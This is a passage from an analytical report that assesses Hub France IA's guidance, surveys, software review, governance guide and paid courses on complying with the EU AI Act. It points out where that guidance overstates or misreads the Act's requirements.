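The Act itself allows some of this flexibility. Article 17 lets a provider adapt its quality management system to its size, and Article 11 lets small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation. The Omnibus extends this kind of relief to somewhat larger companies, according to the Parlement européen's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). A bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance already satisfies much of Article 17's duty to run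 a quality management system. A software company cannot rely on this and may have to build more of the system from scratch.

### The missing standards

The leaflets need to be supplemented with more detail because the AI Act leaves some requirements imprecise. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. In the modelling leaflet, Hub France IA leaves such details to the harmonised standards.

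So far only the quality-management standard, which corresponds to Article 17, has appeared. Like any harmonised standard, it gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, so a provider should check that this has happened before relying on it.

In the meantime, the Hub France IA data leaflet recommends the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Both can help a company organise its work, but neither gives a presumption of conformity. The new European standard is now the better starting point for Article 17.

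### General-purpose models and fine-tuning

The modelling leaflet has a separate checklist for providers of general-purpose models. For their four main duties, the Hub asks for technical documentation that covers the model's limits and weaknesses, information for firms that build on the model, a declaration of respect for EU copyright law, and a summary of the training data, for which the Commission's AI Office supplies a template. The AI Office has had full powers to investigate providers and enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, notes.

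The item on copyright is too weak. Article 53 requires the provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, as the banks' white paper states, and a signed declaration would not show that the provider has one. The provider must also publish the summary of the training data, not just keep it on file.

If a model has systemic risk, its provider must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model should not be classified that way. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Hub recommends recording the tests in a way that an auditor can follow.

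The leaflet overstates the exemption for open-source models. Hub France IA writes that the listed obligations do not apply to models under a free and open licence unless they present systemic risk. But Article 53(2) of the Act exempts these models only from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform downstream firms. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

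It has taken longer to settle what happens when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, that is, continues training it on more specific data. A bank might fine-tune a chatbot on answers that its advisers have marked as good or bad. Writing better prompts or letting the model search the bank's documents does not raise the same question, because these methods, unlike fine-tuning, do not change the model's internal parameters.

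In Hub France IA's *Définitions clés* of September 2024, the Boussole group left open whether fine-tuning was a substantial modification, which could make a deployer responsible as a provider. A footnote in the July 2025 modelling leaflet gives a partial answer. It extends the duties for general-purpose models to companies that fine-tune them, but only for the parts they change or add. The Hub bases this on recital 109.

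Not every company that fine-tunes a model takes on these duties, although the footnote suggests so when read alone. Under the European Commission's guidelines on providers of general-purpose models, also from July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tuned a large model on a few thousand marked answers would use far less than that.

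The Commission's threshold does not settle the Hub's original question about high-risk systems. A bank could stay far below it and still make a substantial modification, for example by fine-tuning a supplier's model for use in credit decisions. Clusif's June 2026 guidance lists retraining and adjusting a model among the changes that may turn a user into a provider. Before fine-tuning a high-risk system, a bank should ask the supplier whether the initial conformity assessment covers the change.

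## Costs, audience and use in French companies

Much of the Hub's guidance assumes that compliance is expensive and that companies need help with it. The Hub's main evidence is a survey published in December 2022, twenty months before the Act entered into force.

### What startups expected to pay

The German initiative appliedAI worked with Hub France IA and similar associations in other countries on its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). In October and November 2022, 113 startups and other AI developers from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden answered a questionnaire. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate one.

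The developers could estimate what compliance would cost their company, and 63 did. Half of them expected between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly 20% expected more. In its 2024 white paper, the banking group described that half as "more than 50%" of the companies surveyed, but it was about 32 companies, or 28% of all the developers who took part.

According to appliedAI, the EU's impact assessment had assumed the same range, so half of the estimates matched the official figure. The Commission's much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000, which the banks had disputed in 2021, was for a single system, whereas the survey asked about the whole company.

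Some answers show why an average would mean little. A French startup with four employees could not give an estimate because it had nobody responsible for quality. A German firm that builds AI to order feared for its survival because each product might need its own conformity assessment. A healthcare startup mentioned certification costs of €300,000 to €400,000, but these came from existing medical device law.

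Between 33% and 50% of the developers thought their main product would be high-risk, while the EU had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be. The comparison is weak because a startup's main product is not a typical AI system. The developers also classified their own products under a draft law, which about a third of them had not studied before the survey. The final Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory or narrow tasks, so a few of these products may no longer be high-risk.

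The survey's summary also overstates the share of startups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. It gives 16%, but the figure in the detailed results is about 12%, and 16% is roughly the share that expected the Act to help their business.

The investors were more pessimistic. About 73% expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, but that was only ten or eleven firms. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* still reported the figure, and Hub France IA cited the survey in its February 2023 position paper as a warning about lost competitiveness and investment.

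The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what some startups feared in 2022, though the associations that ran it wanted the draft changed. Companies cannot use it to set a budget now, because the text has changed, the high-risk deadlines have moved and smaller firms have gained some relief. A company would do better to check first whether any of its systems is high-risk, and then estimate the cost of the work that system still needs.

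The answers about difficulty may have dated less than the cost estimates. The developers found data governance and risk management the hardest requirements, and found documentation, record-keeping and human oversight more manageable. Most wanted practical guidance, case studies or advice, which is roughly what the Hub later set out to provide.

### The review of compliance software

The banking group wanted to know whether better tools could reduce the cost of compliance. From October 2023 to June 2024, Hub France IA reviewed commercial products that might support the steps in its white paper. Some were online platforms that a company could use itself. Others were consulting services whose staff used their own software, sometimes without giving the client access to it.

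The reviewers built a grid with one entry for each step in producing an AI system. They gave each product one of three ratings per step:

- **Covered:** the product provides what a company needs to carry out the step.
- **Partly covered:** the product helps with the step, or the vendor plans to add the necessary features soon.
- **Not covered:** the product offers nothing for the step.

Vendors demonstrated their products, and the reviewers then filled in the grid. They calculated scores from the ratings, added written comments and charted each product's coverage by project phase. The Hub published the product results in a technical note in June 2024. In a white paper a month later, it concluded that coverage was still patchy overall and that no product had become the standard choice.

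The middle rating is too generous. A vendor that had only promised to build a documentation tool would get the same rating as one with a working but incomplete tool, so buyers could not tell them apart by the score alone.

The review was open only to products that a Hub member already used or whose vendor was a member. The Hub acknowledged that this was a panel and not a full survey of the market. The rule also excluded good products that no member knew, and it gave vendors who had joined the association a route into its buying guide.

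Vendor demonstrations and credit for planned features tend to make products look more complete than they are, so the finding of patchy coverage is fairly credible for the products in the panel. It may not apply to the whole market.

The reviewers did not check the products against the Act's requirements because the final text had not yet appeared, so even a product with full marks could have left a company in breach. The review also reflects the needs of banks, and its results are more than two years old. A company choosing software today could reuse the grid, preferably adding a separate rating for planned features and a column for the relevant articles of the Act, but it should test current products itself.

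### A guide written for large organisations

In 2025, the Hub's trustworthy-AI group and the consulting firm Wavestone addressed the broader subject of trustworthy AI in *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*. The paper uses the 2019 definition from the EU's expert group on AI, which says that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It therefore discusses topics that the leaflets on the Act barely mention, such as energy use and employees' fears of being replaced.

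Hub France IA recommends a trustworthy-AI committee that brings together the departments concerned and outside experts, such as academics, lawyers or philosophers. The committee advises on strategy, checks that management's guidelines follow that strategy and helps settle difficult cases. In the fullest version of the model, it meets every two months with staff from compliance, risk, legal, IT and security. It also meets monthly with its representatives in the business units, who review individual projects twice a month. Serious incidents and disputes go to a council that includes the company's executives.

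The committee keeps a register of every AI system in the organisation, with its purpose, data sources, technical design, the people affected and a first assessment of the risk. The company has to ask every department, because the IT department will not know about all of them. A supplier may add AI to existing software without changing the contract, or a marketing team may take out a small subscription without telling the purchasing department.

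The company then screens each system with a short questionnaire to decide which ones need a closer look, because detailed assessments take lawyers and security staff a lot of time. The questionnaire typically has 10 to 30 questions, covering the system's class under the Act, personal data, cybersecurity and any other risk that matters to the company. If a proposed system has high risks and little expected benefit, the company can drop it at this point. Otherwise, specialists examine the risks the screening found, and the project team repeats the risk assessment at each stage of the system's life.

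Training also depends on exposure to AI. Everyone learns the basics, employees whose work AI assists learn to use the systems, and those whose jobs change substantially may need to retrain. The guide ends with five steps for getting started:

1. Assess the current governance, working methods and staff knowledge of AI.
2. Set up the governance and agree on principles.
3. List the AI systems and assess their risks.
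4. Train the staff.
5. Build the principles into the management of every project.

For the first step, the Hub suggests asking employees to rate their own understanding of AI and to answer practical questions, such as which of several tools contain AI. The practical questions are useful because people may not know that they already use AI.

The Hub overstates the Act when it calls the fifth step a regulatory requirement. The Act has detailed rules for developing high-risk systems, but it does not require a company to apply a set of trustworthy-AI principles to every project or to set up a committee. A company can have good reasons to do both, but its compliance plan should not list them as legal duties.

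Wavestone, a consulting firm, supplied three of the five project leaders and four of the 13 other contributors. Such firms may find work helping clients build this kind of organisation, so readers have reason to ask whether each committee is necessary.

### What a small firm can use

The guide's editorial promises a common basis for organisations of every size. But according to its introduction, the guide is aimed at large organisations, which often experiment with AI on a large scale and have complex governance. The introduction mentions the problems of small and medium-sized organisations as a possible subject for later work.

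A small firm can still use parts of the material. For example, a recruitment agency with twenty employees that buys a tool for sorting CVs is the deployer of a high-risk system. It could begin with the inventory and classification that Hub France IA recommends on the July 2024 slide. One employee could do this in a spreadsheet, without a committee.

The agency could then open a project sheet. Hub France IA (2025) designed the sheet as a source for the legal documentation, so the agency would not have to collect the same information twice. It could take the scoping questions from the leaflet on business needs (Hub France IA, 2025) and record why it decided to go ahead. Hub France IA's handover leaflet would help it name the users, train them and check that they use the tool as intended. It could skip most of the modelling leaflet, because the supplier builds the model.

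The trustworthy-AI guide usefully adds that suppliers should be able to provide a risk classification, technical documentation and a risk assessment. But the Act entitles a deployer only to instructions for use, while the provider keeps the full technical documentation for the authorities. If the agency wanted more, it would have to negotiate it in the contract, and a firm of twenty people may have little bargaining power.

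The leaflets are less helpful to the supplier of the CV tool, especially if it is also small. The supplier needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and the leaflets do not explain how a few people could manage both. Hub France IA's 2025 presentation lists projects that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, but adopting AI is different from making a high-risk product comply with the law.

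The French digital industry association Numeum wrote its *Guide de mise en œuvre de l'AI Act* (2025) with Cigref, an association of large companies and public bodies that use digital technology. The guide has a wider stated audience, which is every organisation subject to the Act. In it, Numeum advises building compliance into products, services and uses from the start. Numeum also disputes the view that the Act mainly threatens innovation, a view close to the one Hub France IA and its partners took in the 2022 survey. The Hub's leaflets follow the phases of a single AI project, so they suit a team that already has one. Its guide with Wavestone covers more ethical and organisational questions but is meant for a narrower group of readers.

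### Courses and webinars

The Hub's leaflets and guides are free to download, but it charges for its courses. The table summarises six programmes, most from November 2024. Prices are per person, before VAT.

| Course | Length and format | Intended public | Members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentials of the Act | 30 online lessons in English, 2.5 to 3 hours | Directors, managers, developers | No separate price | €575 |
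| Analysis and implementation | Six sessions, 15 hours in total | Compliance officers, lawyers, technical leads, decision-makers | €2,300 | €2,775 |
| Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Two online sessions, 4 hours in total | Risk and compliance staff, developers | €935 | €1,120 |
| Implications for the company | 4 hours, in-house | Management, data leads, lawyers | €2,125 | €2,500 |
| Rules and action plan | One day, in-house | AI, compliance, legal and purchasing teams | €2,150 | €2,580 |
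| AI in banking and finance, including the Act | 7 hours, in person or remote | Managers, project leaders, regulatory experts | No separate price | €550 |

Hub France IA's self-study course *EU AI Act* (2024) requires no previous knowledge of AI, but participants need English, which may put off some small French firms. It covers definitions, the main articles and conformity assessment, and participants can talk to an expert. Hub France IA's finance course (2024) costs slightly less and lasts longer, but the Act is only one of its subjects.

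The 15-hour workshop has the most practical content. Hub France IA (2024) limits it to 15 participants and spends half the time on real cases, including difficult classifications and simulated audits. The shorter workshop on high-risk systems, Hub France IA's *EU AI Act*, covers the steps of a conformity assessment, which the leaflets leave out. This workshop is probably the most relevant of the six for the small supplier of a CV tool.

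The in-house courses would be expensive for a small firm. At the listed price, a non-member sending five people to the half-day course would pay €12,500. The one-day workshop costs only slightly more per person. Hub France IA (2024) adapts it to the company's own systems, and it ends with an action plan.

Other providers offer cheaper courses. ORSYS's 14-hour course, *EXIN Artificial Intelligence Compliance Professional (AICP), certification EXIN*, has dates in 2026 and costs €1,960 before VAT, or €140 an hour. The Hub's 15-hour workshop costs €185 an hour for non-members and €153 for members. In Luxembourg, House of Training offers a four-hour course in French, *Comprendre et appliquer le règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (EU AI Act)*, for €175. The courses differ in depth, but a firm that only needs an introduction has little reason to pay for a tailored session.

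Hub France IA tells companies that its half-day course, *Comprendre les implications du règlement européen sur l’IA*, will enable them to meet the training requirement in Article 4. This promise, made in the course programme, is legally doubtful. Training a few managers and lawyers can be part of the necessary measures, but it does little for the recruiters who use a CV tool every day. The Act requires a company to take those recruiters' knowledge and the context of use into account.

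Under "certification", the Hub lists Qualiopi for the half-day course. Qualiopi is a French quality mark for how a provider organises its training, and it does not assess whether the legal content is correct. For the self-study course, the Hub mentions a listing in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which does not certify participants. Among the programmes that give dates, the latest sessions took place in spring 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, so a buyer should ask whether the Hub has updated the material.

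There is less information about webinars. A documented June 2025 session on maintenance software shows that the Boussole group took the Act to people outside legal departments, but not how many attended or what they did afterwards.

### Who uses the guidance

The three banks provide the best evidence that the method is partly based on real work. In the 2024 white paper, their experts describe good practice from their own experience. The banks already had model reviews and internal audits. They influenced the Hub, but their co-authorship does not show that they later adopted the project sheet or the Boussole group's checklists.

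Contributors to the trustworthy-AI guide include employees of SNCF, La Poste and the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, as well as several small firms. Their involvement does not mean that their employers have adopted the guide, which names no organisation that has followed its five steps. The guide refers to the insurer MAIF, which asked a group of employees for recommendations on generative AI, but MAIF published those recommendations in November 2024, before the guide appeared.

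Citations are also weak evidence of use so far. The trustworthy-AI guide refers readers to the Boussole group's leaflets and the banks' white paper, and the leaflets refer to the white paper, but all of these references come from the Hub's own publications. A reference in a supervisor's guidance or a company's internal procedure would be much stronger evidence.

On its homepage, Hub France IA describes the leaflets as help for professionals who need to work out which rules apply to them and when. Its member organisations are a potential audience, but the Hub does not appear to have published download figures or an outside evaluation, so the number of French companies that use its guidance is unknown.
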